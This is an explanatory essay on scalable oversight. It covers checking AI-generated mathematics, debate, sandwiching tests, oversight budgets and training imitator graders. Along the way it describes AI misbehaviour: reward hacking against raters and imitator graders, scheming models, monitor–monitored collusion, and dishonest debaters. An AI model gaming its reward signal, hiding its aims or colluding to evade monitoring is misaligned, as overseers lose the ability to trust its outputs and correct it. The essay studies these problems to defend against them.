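# Evaluating AI outputs that no single person can check: whether any workable procedure exists, and what it costs

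## Outputs that one person cannot check

Before anyone relies on an AI system's work, or trains a model to produce more of it, somebody has to judge whether the work is good. A person can judge a short email or a simple sum by reading it. Longer and more technical outputs call for an evaluation procedure, a fixed set of steps that uses people, and possibly other AI systems, to reach a verdict on how good the output is. A verdict can be "right" or "wrong", a score, or a choice of the better of two outputs. The judge is the person who gives the verdict, or in some experiments a weaker model instead. Researchers have proposed several procedures for outputs that no single person can check, but have not settled whether any of them is reliable with a practical number of human judgements and amount of computing time.

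### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts to a public repository. An unreleased model had produced most of the material, with purported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

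Some of the manuscripts came with a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number of main results with a Lean version at 300, which fits the 42 per cent that Techno-Science gave. A mathematician working alone can check one of these results without reading the argument, however long it is. If the checker accepts the code, the formal theorem follows from the axioms. The mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that it means what the English sentence claims.

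She still does not know whether the written paper is right. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and had released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two do not correspond. His team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, which OpenAI confirmed, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* recounts. The damage is probably limited. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So the theorem may well be true, but no machine has checked the written argument. Hansen also argues that translating mathematical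 prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim covers all possible texts and does not establish how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. The mistranslations he collected are more useful evidence on that.

For the other results, more than half of the total, a mathematician has to read the manuscript, and the prospects for that are poor. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but he cannot say which. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to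 read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lee also asked one of OpenAI's public models about a high-profile result, and it returned the verdict "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the manuscript cannot tell which model is right, and so has two AI outputs to judge instead of one.

Even after a computer has checked a proof and a specialist has read it, it may be unclear whether the result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published a paper of nearly 250 pages with ten results, and experts who went through it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent literature without proper citation. Outsiders also cannot confirm how the model arrived at its results. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as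 unverified until other people can run the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats this advice.

### Why human ratings reward what looks good

The same difficulty has worse consequences during training, because raters' judgments change the model itself. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The first model is then trained to increase this predicted score, called the reward signal. The method uses raters' opinions as a substitute for measuring correctness directly, which is harmless while raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, a plausible wrong answer gets the same score as a correct one, or a higher score if it reads better, so training moves the model towards answers that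 read better.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates the problem with a physicist who is paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson. She has little reason to work hard and some reason to prefer an appealing mistake. One of the test questions is whether the water level in a glass falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble adds almost no weight. But "it falls, because the bubble was taking up room" sounds plausible to most people, so the physicist could give that answer with little effort and still be paid.

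Barnes and colleagues also cite a case from machine learning in which a rater watched flat video clips of an agent acting in a three-dimensional simulator. The agent learned behaviour that looked right in the clips but was wrong in three dimensions. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The rater could not see depth, so the reward signal contained no information about it.

### Time, expertise and the limits of study

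People fail to check outputs for different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The most obvious obstacle is time, because there can be too much output for even a competent person to check. In 2025, three former medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded an OpenAI model's answers to that year's six problems, which is a manageable afternoon or two of work. Training on such proofs would require grading a great many attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had remarked a month earlier that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". Paying more graders helps up to a point. Checking a sample also helps if errors are common enough to show up in it.

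A layperson who lacks the expertise to check an output would have to become a specialist first, however much time they had. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by specialists. It conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such cases "is hard to establish without expert review". After expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely correct and lost confidence in another, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Checking such work requires finding the right specialist, and there may be only a dozen in the world, all with little time to spare.

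The last possibility is an output that nobody could check, however long they studied it. An example would be a forecast that a model drew from more data than a person could read in a lifetime, with no argument that a person could follow. It is hard to name a definite present-day case. Mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it is "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from its 166 pages. In the same report, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. If he is right, the obstacle is time and bad exposition. People can also know an answer without being able to argue for it. In the 2019 research at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour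 of slinky springs. Videos settled the answer, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. An AI system might often be in that position, and a judge who had only its arguments to go on would be unable to tell whether it was right.

### Work that nobody understands whole

One might reply that a single person has never been able to check very much. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, and a company's directors sign accounts that they could not have prepared. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005 and other mathematicians have helped extend to about 7,654 pages. Someone who cites a theorem from it relies on colleagues for most of the results that the theorem depends on.

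There are decent reasons to expect the same of AI work. Groups check such work by dividing it into parts, giving each part to someone who understands it, and having others check how the parts fit together. This method doesn't obviously require a human author. The October manuscripts offer some support, because outside experts spotted the sign error almost at once, though no individual could have gone through the whole release.

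But the reasons against are stronger than they may look. In a firm or a science, someone understood each part when they made it, and a colleague can ask them about it. With an AI-written proof, there may be no such person. Two human referees also have different training and tend to miss different things, while a thousand copies of one model are likely to share a blind spot, so a thousand approvals may be little better evidence than one. Finally, Lee points out that refereeing a long technical paper can take years. That was tolerable when writing one also took years, but it is less so if AI can write them much faster.

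Institutions also depend on openness and accountability for mistakes, which AI companies do not always provide. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. Five readers are better than one, but in mathematics anyone who doubts a proof can ordinarily read it. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports the view of the independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about its October release. The group holds that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding, collective checking and responsibility for what gets published.

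The comparison with firms and sciences suggests that a group can check what no single member can, if every part of the output has a checker who can tell good work from bad and if the checkers do not all fail together. For AI outputs, many of those checkers would have to be AI systems, so an evaluation procedure would have to ensure that a judge can rely on them.

### Scalable oversight, and how to test it

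The research field that works on this goal is called scalable oversight, and its definition has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, introduced the term for the problem of making a system respect those parts of its objective that are too expensive to evaluate often during training. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose user could judge the result properly by inspecting the room for a few hours, but could not do so after every training run. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to the task. This definition extends the problem from outputs that take too long to check to those that need expertise the supervisor lacks, and those that nobody could learn to judge.

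A procedure for evaluating such outputs is hard to test, because nobody can check its verdicts either. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, named for the AI system's position between a group of people less capable than it at the task and a group more capable. The experimenters choose a task that specialists can do but that neither unaided laypeople nor the current AI system can do reliably. Laypeople then follow the procedure with the AI system's help but no access to the specialists. The experimenters treat the specialists' answers as correct and count how often the laypeople's verdicts agree with them. Bowman and colleagues used this design in their 2022 experiment.

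Sandwiching tests only tasks that some people can already do. It can imitate a judge who lacks time or expertise by using a hurried or untrained person, but it cannot imitate an output that defeats everyone, because there would be no answer key. Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than successes. Barnes and colleagues argued that a procedure that fails when the expert is an ordinary human physicist will probably fail with a system that knows far more physics. Success shows only that the procedure worked for the gap between the judge and the expert in that test, and whether it would work for a larger gap is a matter of judgement. Formal mathematics is a partial exception, because a Lean check can supply the answer key even where no specialist could. It is also an untypical subject, and Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for it, so they focused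 on fuzzier reasoning.

Debate is the best-studied candidate procedure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, a judge decides which argued better, and the winner receives the reward in training. The judge need not follow either argument in full, because each debater has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the other's argument, and the dispute can narrow, round by round, to a claim small enough for the judge to settle. If lies are harder to defend than true statements in a debate, the honest debater (the one who defends the correct answer and makes only claims it believes) should usually win, even when both debaters know much more than the judge. This depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a bad argument, and on the judge being able to recognise the flaw once it is pointed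 out.

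## Why ask first whether any procedure works

An evaluation procedure may give wrong verdicts, or it may give correct ones that cost more than anyone will pay or arrive too late to help the person who wanted them. Researchers have tended to study these problems one at a time. Some study whether a procedure gives correct verdicts without settling what the verdicts are for. Others ask whether it can give correct verdicts at all before they try to make it cheap. No single work seems to argue for both approaches, and each approach has gaps.

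### Judging an output and using the verdict

People want verdicts on AI outputs for different purposes. A developer may use them as a reward signal for training. A company that has given an AI agent access to its computers may want to audit a suspicious action, such as an attempt to copy the customer database. An editor or a software team may need to decide whether to accept a piece of work.

All of them need the verdict to be correct. If a reviewer wrongly passes a faulty program, the software team ships the fault. If the same verdict is used in training, the model learns to write more programs like the faulty one. A procedure that can tell good programs from bad ones would serve everybody on the list, so it makes sense to study the verdict by itself.

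Machine learning researchers have built a related split into training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) separated learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general research programme. In principle, the split lets a developer examine or replace the model that predicts raters' choices without redesigning the rest of the system.

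The purposes differ in the errors they can tolerate. Training averages over many verdicts, so a judge who errs at random one time in ten mostly slows it down. A judge who always falls for the same trick is much worse, because the model will learn the trick in training. An editor with one manuscript gets no benefit from averaging. She needs the verdict on that manuscript to be right, and the procedure's accuracy on manuscripts in general is little comfort to her.

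### What correct verdicts would be good for

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has informally described how debate can be used for both training and auditing. The debaters, usually copies of one model, argue over two outputs that a model produced for the same task. The judge's preference determines which debater receives a reward of +1 and which receives −1, and the developer also uses it to train the model that produced the outputs. The developer can later run the debaters again to audit an especially suspicious action.

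Shah says his broader aim is to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted, as when the physicist gives her lay employer an appealing wrong answer. He hopes debate would make this less likely. He thinks it would probably also reduce scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well until it can safely stop. He does not claim that a good reward signal is enough, because a model can learn the right behaviour in training and still generalise badly to new situations.

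Shah had said that debaters have an incentive to say which output is better. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if the procedure assigns each debater a side, each has an incentive to praise its own side whatever the truth. Shah agreed and said the hope is instead that the argument brings out the relevant information and the judge then chooses correctly. He also sketched a version in which the first debater picks the output it will defend, which would give it a reason to pick the better one.

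Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that people want good reward signals for several reasons and should distinguish between them. He accepts that a flawed signal might make a model more likely to scheme, but doesn't expect the effect to be overwhelming. He doubts that training on a flawed signal would lead directly to a catastrophe, because earlier models would exploit the same kinds of flaw with milder results, and people would notice. He does expect a model that has learned to exploit its reward signal to be less useful than it could have been. He considers more useful AI the most important benefit of research on scalable oversight.

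Shah agreed that the distinction matters but disagreed about how large the effects are. He is very uncertain how much bad reward signals encourage scheming, and thinks the effect could be large. He also thinks that making models more useful can itself improve safety. If better training makes a smaller model as competent as a larger one, developers can use the smaller one, which he thinks is less likely to scheme.

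Shlegeris's point about early warning is plausible for mistakes that show up in ordinary use, such as programs that crash. It is less convincing for the outputs that matter most here, because a user who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may take a long time to notice that the answers have got worse. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the argument. Who is right makes little difference to the design of a procedure, since both men want the same correct verdicts, but it matters more for how many mistakes to tolerate. A fairly good procedure is quite useful if the aim is a more useful model, but if bad signals produce schemers, the last few errors could do the most harm.

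### How the use affects the verdict

Separating a verdict from its use becomes harder when timing matters. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Shlegeris describes two ways a procedure of adequate quality can still fall short. Its throughput may be too low, so a fixed budget buys too few verdicts, or its latency may be too high, so each verdict arrives too late. A mathematician can wait a month for a verdict on a proof, but an agent halfway through repairing a server can't wait that long for permission to take the next step, or at least becomes much less efficient if it does. Latency also harms training in which a model keeps producing new outputs and learning from the verdicts on them, because the model has changed by the time a verdict arrives.

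When a verdict is slow, people can often wait for it before acting. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term decisions, because people can delay an action that might be catastrophic and gather more information. It gives the exception of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right immediately. Most audits of AI agents probably fall between these cases. Waiting is safe but costs money, and the people who pay will be tempted to stop waiting.

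Rare, catastrophic actions pose a different problem. Training can still succeed despite a few wrong verdicts, but a company may not survive one wrong verdict about an agent that is about to destroy its records. Shlegeris points out that using debate to catch such actions is basically what he calls untrusted monitoring, where one possibly untrustworthy model watches another, so the people in charge have to worry that the two will collude.

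Shah had suggested that debate training would at least make models better monitors, and Shlegeris objected to this too. Dangerous actions are rare, so a developer who wants to train a monitor has to manufacture examples of them. The developer then already knows the correct verdict on each example and doesn't need a debate to find it. Shah answered that a model trained to reason through debate, then simply asked to monitor, might rely less on accidental features of the manufactured examples. He added that some supposedly dangerous examples would turn out to be harmless, and that debate could help relabel them and so reduce false alarms. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make debate an aid to monitoring and don't solve the collusion problem.

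Whether a debate's verdict can be trusted also depends on how earlier verdicts were used. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in 2021, Beth Barnes said that someone who runs a single debate has no particular reason to believe the result. The winner's answer is probably good only if the loser was competent enough to raise the relevant criticisms, and training on earlier verdicts is supposed to make it competent. In an example from Irving and Askell, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and the first has no answer. If the first debater is very good, the traveller can infer that its other objections to Bali would have failed too, because it would have used a better one if it had one. If it is a poor debater, she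 learns only that this objection fails. An editor therefore can't use debate to judge a single manuscript unless somebody has already trained the debaters well.

The last difficulty, which applies to every procedure, is that training a model towards answers that look good also changes which outputs the judge sees. A judge who is right about 95 per cent of ordinary outputs will see more of the kinds that fool her, so her accuracy can fall even if she judges exactly as before. Paul Christiano, in early writing about how to reward AI systems, gave the example of a system that has to draw an original picture and instead adapts an existing one. The system needs to look at only one picture to cheat, but the judge would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure of catching it. Testing the judge on honest drawings would not reveal this weakness.

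A test of a procedure therefore has to include outputs designed to fool the judge. Success on a convenient sample of outputs doesn't justify using the procedure for every purpose.

### A high bar before a low price

Christiano also separated whether a procedure exists from what resources it needs. He asked how to evaluate an AI system's behaviour so that its best strategy is to behave well, and allowed the evaluation to consult a smarter, well-behaved agent any number of times. He recognised that this might take too many resources to carry out, and left that problem to other techniques. Even with unlimited consultation, he did not find a satisfactory method, as the forged picture illustrates, so trying to reduce the resources needed would have been premature.

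Barnes and colleagues organised their research on debate at OpenAI in a similar way, aiming for either of two results. The positive result would be a form of debate that works reliably on the hardest questions they could find, against the most devious debaters. Developers could then use it to train systems that know more than the judge. The negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem that makes debate impossible for some class of questions, though a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably wins would also count. Besides the warning about more capable systems, such a failure would show roughly what a model might learn to exploit if trained on the judges' verdicts.

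They therefore ran debates and, when one failed, tried to state the problem precisely before changing the rules to deal with it. If the debates worked, they planned to try harder to break them with more difficult questions, outside attackers and cash bounties. They left making the new rules practical for human debaters to the end of each cycle.

The researchers also aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and for participants to come away feeling that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage. This replaced an earlier plan to collect many verdicts from online workers and test whether debate made judges more accurate than they were with no information, or after reading one explanation, which might be for the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers worried that online workers would rush. But careful judges who could question the debaters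 and spent about an hour on a debate did not get reliable results either, and the team concluded that it should fix the procedure before measuring small differences.

The choice of bar affects how many verdicts an experiment needs. Suppose that laypeople answer 60 per cent of questions correctly without help and 65 per cent with the procedure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of statistical significance, an experimenter needs about 1,500 verdicts with the procedure and 1,500 without it. Showing that a procedure misses a 90 per cent bar can take far fewer. If judges get 6 debates out of 20 wrong, the experimenter can be fairly sure that it does, because a procedure with 90 per cent accuracy would make that many errors or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Showing that a procedure clears the bar takes more verdicts, but 29 correct in a row would be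 good evidence that its accuracy exceeds 90 per cent on questions of that kind.

Barnes made the same argument in 2025, in a discussion of newer theoretical work on debate. She preferred experiments that test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the correct answer very reliably. Experiments that look for a significant improvement over a baseline need many examples, so each one has to be shallow enough to take little effort. Another participant agreed, and thought that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problems that the OpenAI team ran into.

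Small gains are worrying for another reason. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may amplify whatever the judge brings to it. It would help a judge who can follow an argument and give up a bias when someone points it out, but it might hurt one who enjoys hearing his prejudices confirmed, because a skilled debater would confirm them. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and below it, more debate or better debaters would make the verdicts worse. They present this as an intuition, but if it is right, it is a good reason to check whether the judges are above the threshold before economising.

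The high bar also has problems. Ninety per cent accuracy is high for a layperson judging a physics debate, but not very high for a judge whose verdicts will train a powerful model, particularly if the errors all come from one dishonest strategy. The OpenAI target also depended more on speed than it first appears to, because it gave judges at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues were looking for a procedure that was reliable and already fairly quick for the judge, so one that needed ten days would have missed their target, however accurate it was.

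### When people could check, but not often enough

Shlegeris focuses on AI systems that take a great many actions, any one of which a human could eventually understand, but only by spending a prohibitive amount of time. He considers this case more central to scalable oversight than the one people usually imagine, in which an extremely capable AI system takes actions with subtle properties that humans can't understand, though he agrees that case matters too. In the case he focuses on, procedures such as debate would be valuable because they reduce the human time needed for oversight of a given quality, or improve the quality of oversight for a given amount of time.

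According to a reply in the discussion below the post, a reviewer understands an action in this sense if they know how good the AI's answer was, even if they don't know the best thing to do. The example is an agent that writes code to fix a bug, runs tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer needs to understand some parts of the program, what the tests cover and what the change was meant to do. Judging whether the change is any good and whether it adds a vulnerability may then take a long time, but it is clear what the work involves.

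Shlegeris's argument centres on the per-action budget, the amount of human labour a project spends on checking each AI action. A project with many actions to oversee can spend far less on each one than its total budget, and the amount it spends determines how subtle a problem reviewers will catch. If an action is so subtle that the whole budget would not suffice, it makes no difference whether one says that people can't understand it or that they don't have enough labour to. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative systems that are not enormously smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that would escape detection if the entire project worked on it, though very plausible that a reviewer with the usual amount of time would miss it.

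Shlegeris thinks researchers should find out how many verdicts it takes to train very powerful models. If larger models learn more from each verdict, the best policy may be to collect far fewer verdicts than developers do now and spend much more on each. One reader pointed him to a paper that found larger models learning more efficiently, but in a setting with several interacting agents, so it is only weak evidence. Shlegeris also wants studies of how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent, for instance in searching code for hidden backdoors. He thinks researchers should think of themselves as able to produce a few good verdicts, slowly and with difficulty, much as people who look for ways around a model's safety training can find them but need a long time for each.

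Shlegeris's view conflicts with the existence-first approach. He thinks a competent person with enough time could reliably check most outputs, so the interesting questions are about how much time that takes. He offers no measurements to show that this holds for most dangerous outputs, and his claim covers only systems somewhat beyond human ability. But the earlier difficulty in naming a present-day output that people couldn't check even with unlimited time gives his view some support.

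The failed debates at OpenAI are weak evidence against Shlegeris's view. Intelligent people spent an hour on a short physics question and still could not reliably tell the honest debater from the dishonest one. More time doesn't necessarily help a judge when somebody is using it to mislead her. But with several weeks and a textbook, she could probably have learned enough physics to answer the question herself, as Shlegeris would predict.

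The two sides also have more in common than their slogans suggest. Both accept that some outputs are beyond any affordable human review, and both favour working on cases that are hard for the judge but where researchers can establish the truth with effort. If powerful models learn best from a few expensive verdicts, developers will need to know how accurate a verdict can get when they spend heavily on it, which is close to what Barnes wanted to find out. At least one researcher who works on debate theory endorsed "the quantitative story" under Shlegeris's post and linked to results on how few human judgements debate needs.

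A sensible order of work probably draws on both approaches. When a cheap procedure fails, nobody can tell whether it needed more money or a better design. An expensive procedure that works provides correct verdicts, which researchers can then use to check cheaper versions. But "at any price" can't be taken literally, because nobody will run a procedure that costs more than the project it supervises.

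### A budget for 100,000 outputs

If an AI system produced 100,000 technical reports and an expert needed 40 hours to judge each one properly, judging them all would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 experts working for a year. No developer is likely to pay for that, and many fields don't have 2,000 experts.

Now suppose that someone finds a procedure, perhaps a form of debate, that gives equally good verdicts in 10 hours. Using it on every report would still take 1 million hours. Using it on 500 reports chosen at random would take 5,000 hours, or two or three people working for a year. Together, the two changes cut the time by a factor of 800, with a factor of 4 from the better procedure and a factor of 200 from judging fewer reports. Spreading the same 5,000 hours evenly over all the reports would give each one three minutes, which is too short to judge much beyond the prose when a full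 judgment takes 10 hours.

The 500 verdicts give a decent estimate of how often the system makes ordinary mistakes. If 50 of the reports are bad, roughly a tenth of the rest are probably bad too. The verdicts are much less useful for estimating rare faults. Even if the experts found no dangerous report in the sample, there could easily be several hundred among the 100,000, because a sample of this size has a 95 per cent chance of including one only when the rate reaches about 0.6 per cent, or 600 reports. The sample also doesn't show which of the other 99,500 reports to trust.

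The developer can train a second model to imitate the 500 verdicts and let it judge the remaining reports. This takes almost no human time and fixes both throughput and latency, since a model can return a verdict in seconds. But the second model adds its own errors to the experts'. If it disagrees with the expert procedure on 4 per cent of the remaining reports, it misjudges nearly 4,000. That may be acceptable for deciding which reports to read first, but it is more dangerous in training, where the first model can learn to exploit the disagreements.

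### Imitating the judge

Imitating a judge to save labour is an old idea in this field. In *Efficient feedback*, published on Arbital, Christiano described the expense of human feedback as an obstacle both to controlling AI systems and to researching how to control them. Among other remedies, he proposed training a second model to predict people's ratings, which is now a common method, and asking people only about the cases from which that model would learn most.

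He also explained why one large collection of ratings isn't enough. Someone who trains a model to recognise cats can reuse the same labelled photographs for every later model. But a model that writes answers keeps producing new ones, and as it improves, these include kinds of answer that nobody has rated. So people have to keep rating answers throughout training.

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method works when a person can judge easily. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agents' interactions, and taught some new behaviours with about an hour of human time. Barnes expected the method to work for debate too. She told Filan that a model could learn to imitate the human judges, and that this should be easier than the original problem because the judge only has to assess a contained part of a transcript.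 Developers would have to update the model as the debates changed.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of these savings on hard-to-judge work. Ye and Benton study the situation Shlegeris described, where experts can still judge an output but models produce far too many for them to judge them all. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments for AI safety research. In both cases a stronger model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and scoring it. A copy of the small model then learned to imitate the stronger model and provided the reward signal, and the stronger model supplied fresh assessments at intervals.

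First they established a ceiling by training on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the quality of the stories by 39 points out of 100. Then they measured what share of the possible improvement the cheaper methods achieved:

| How the imitator learned from the expert | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
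| Instructions or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the assessments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The top row looks slightly better than it should, because Ye and Benton used the expert to pick the point just before the results got worse. For the experiment plans, further training helped but better instructions didn't. A tenfold saving with no loss would matter a great deal to anyone paying experts by the hour.

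The new error also appeared in the experiments. When the small model trained against an imitator that had only a grading prompt, the expert's opinion of its work improved at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the imitator's scores kept rising. This damage was hard to reverse. The imitator also matched the expert less well as training went on, because the model's outputs drifted away from those on which the imitator and the expert had agreed. Training the imitator on the expert's written assessments helped a good deal. An imitator that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most thorough version that used the text.

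Christiano's other suggestion worked less well. Ye and Benton tried prompting the imitator with the outputs on which it was most uncertain, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method made it agree with the expert more than randomly chosen outputs did. They tested these methods only for prompts, so choosing outputs this way may still help with further training.

Judging by their numbers, the 500 verdicts in the invented example are probably too few. They needed about 1,000 assessments just to measure cleanly how well an imitator agreed with the expert, and the version of further training that used the fewest assessments began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. At 10 hours each, 3,000 verdicts would take 30,000 hours, which is six times the 5,000 hours available in the example but less than 1 per cent of the 4 million hours needed to judge everything in full.

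The study covers two tasks and one or two training runs for each method, so the exact savings could easily differ elsewhere. A larger limitation is that the study used a model as the "expert" and treated its opinion as the truth. Ye and Benton measured how efficiently one can reproduce an expert's verdicts, so a developer who used their method with a mistaken expert would reproduce the mistakes.

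## What debate can verify if the debaters have unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed the debate procedure, proves that a judge who can check only small steps can reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond her own ability. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### The rules of the game

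Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

Under the 2018 rules, the debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But experimenters usually assign one debater a wrong answer, because they want to test whether honest debaters beat dishonest ones, and human debaters might otherwise tell the truth out of habit.

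The proposal rests on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that the game's equilibria are honest. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. In an honest equilibrium, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as an empirical question and say it could hold in some settings and fail in others.

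The holiday debate between Alaska and Bali comes from their paper, and a variant of it shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can say which of any two she prefers. Working alone, she would need 999 comparisons to find the best one. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob may name another, and the judge makes at most one comparison, between those two. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice's best strategy is to name the best destination.

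Debates stay short because a debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she has admitted that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The theory assumes fully trained debaters, who should have started with their best argument. The rule would not suit a conversation between friends, who are supposed to learn from each other.

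### What a judge can settle alone, with an adviser or with two debaters

To work out how much debate can verify, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. A program that takes n² or n³ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not, because the number of steps doubles with every symbol added to the question.

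P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a road map contains a route between two given towns. A judge who works alone can settle only problems in P, because she has to find the answer herself.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check, in polynomial time, a proof that the answer is yes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Known methods for finding such a trip can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. A judge with one adviser can therefore verify a yes answer to any problem in NP without trusting the adviser, because a route that misses a point will fail the check. But if the adviser says that no such trip exists, it generally has no short proof, and she cannot tell whether it is lying.

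A second debater solves that problem. If Alice wrongly says that there is no round trip, Bob can show the judge one. If he doesn't, the judge sides with Alice.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of P and NP, and most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that it also contains much harder problems. One candidate is deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go when the rules limit the number of moves. A computer could try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, but this would take exponential time. According to the theorem in the 2018 paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after a perfectly played debate of polynomially many statements.

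The core of the proof is a correspondence between games and logical formulas. With a single adviser, the answer is yes if there exists a statement x that makes the judge accept. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs something stronger: there has to exist an x such that, for all y, the judge still accepts. A longer debate gives a longer formula:

*there exists x₁ such that for all x₂ there exists x₃ such that for all x₄ … the judge accepts (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …).*

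Alice's turns correspond to "there exists", because she needs only one good statement each time, and Bob's to "for all", because Alice must be able to win whatever he says. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with polynomially many turns and a final test that a polynomial-time program can run. With that program as the judge, the winner of a perfectly played debate shows whether the answer is yes or no.

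Go is again a helpful comparison. Two strong players can settle who wins from a given position by playing the game out. A novice who knows the rules and can count the score can referee without understanding any of the moves.

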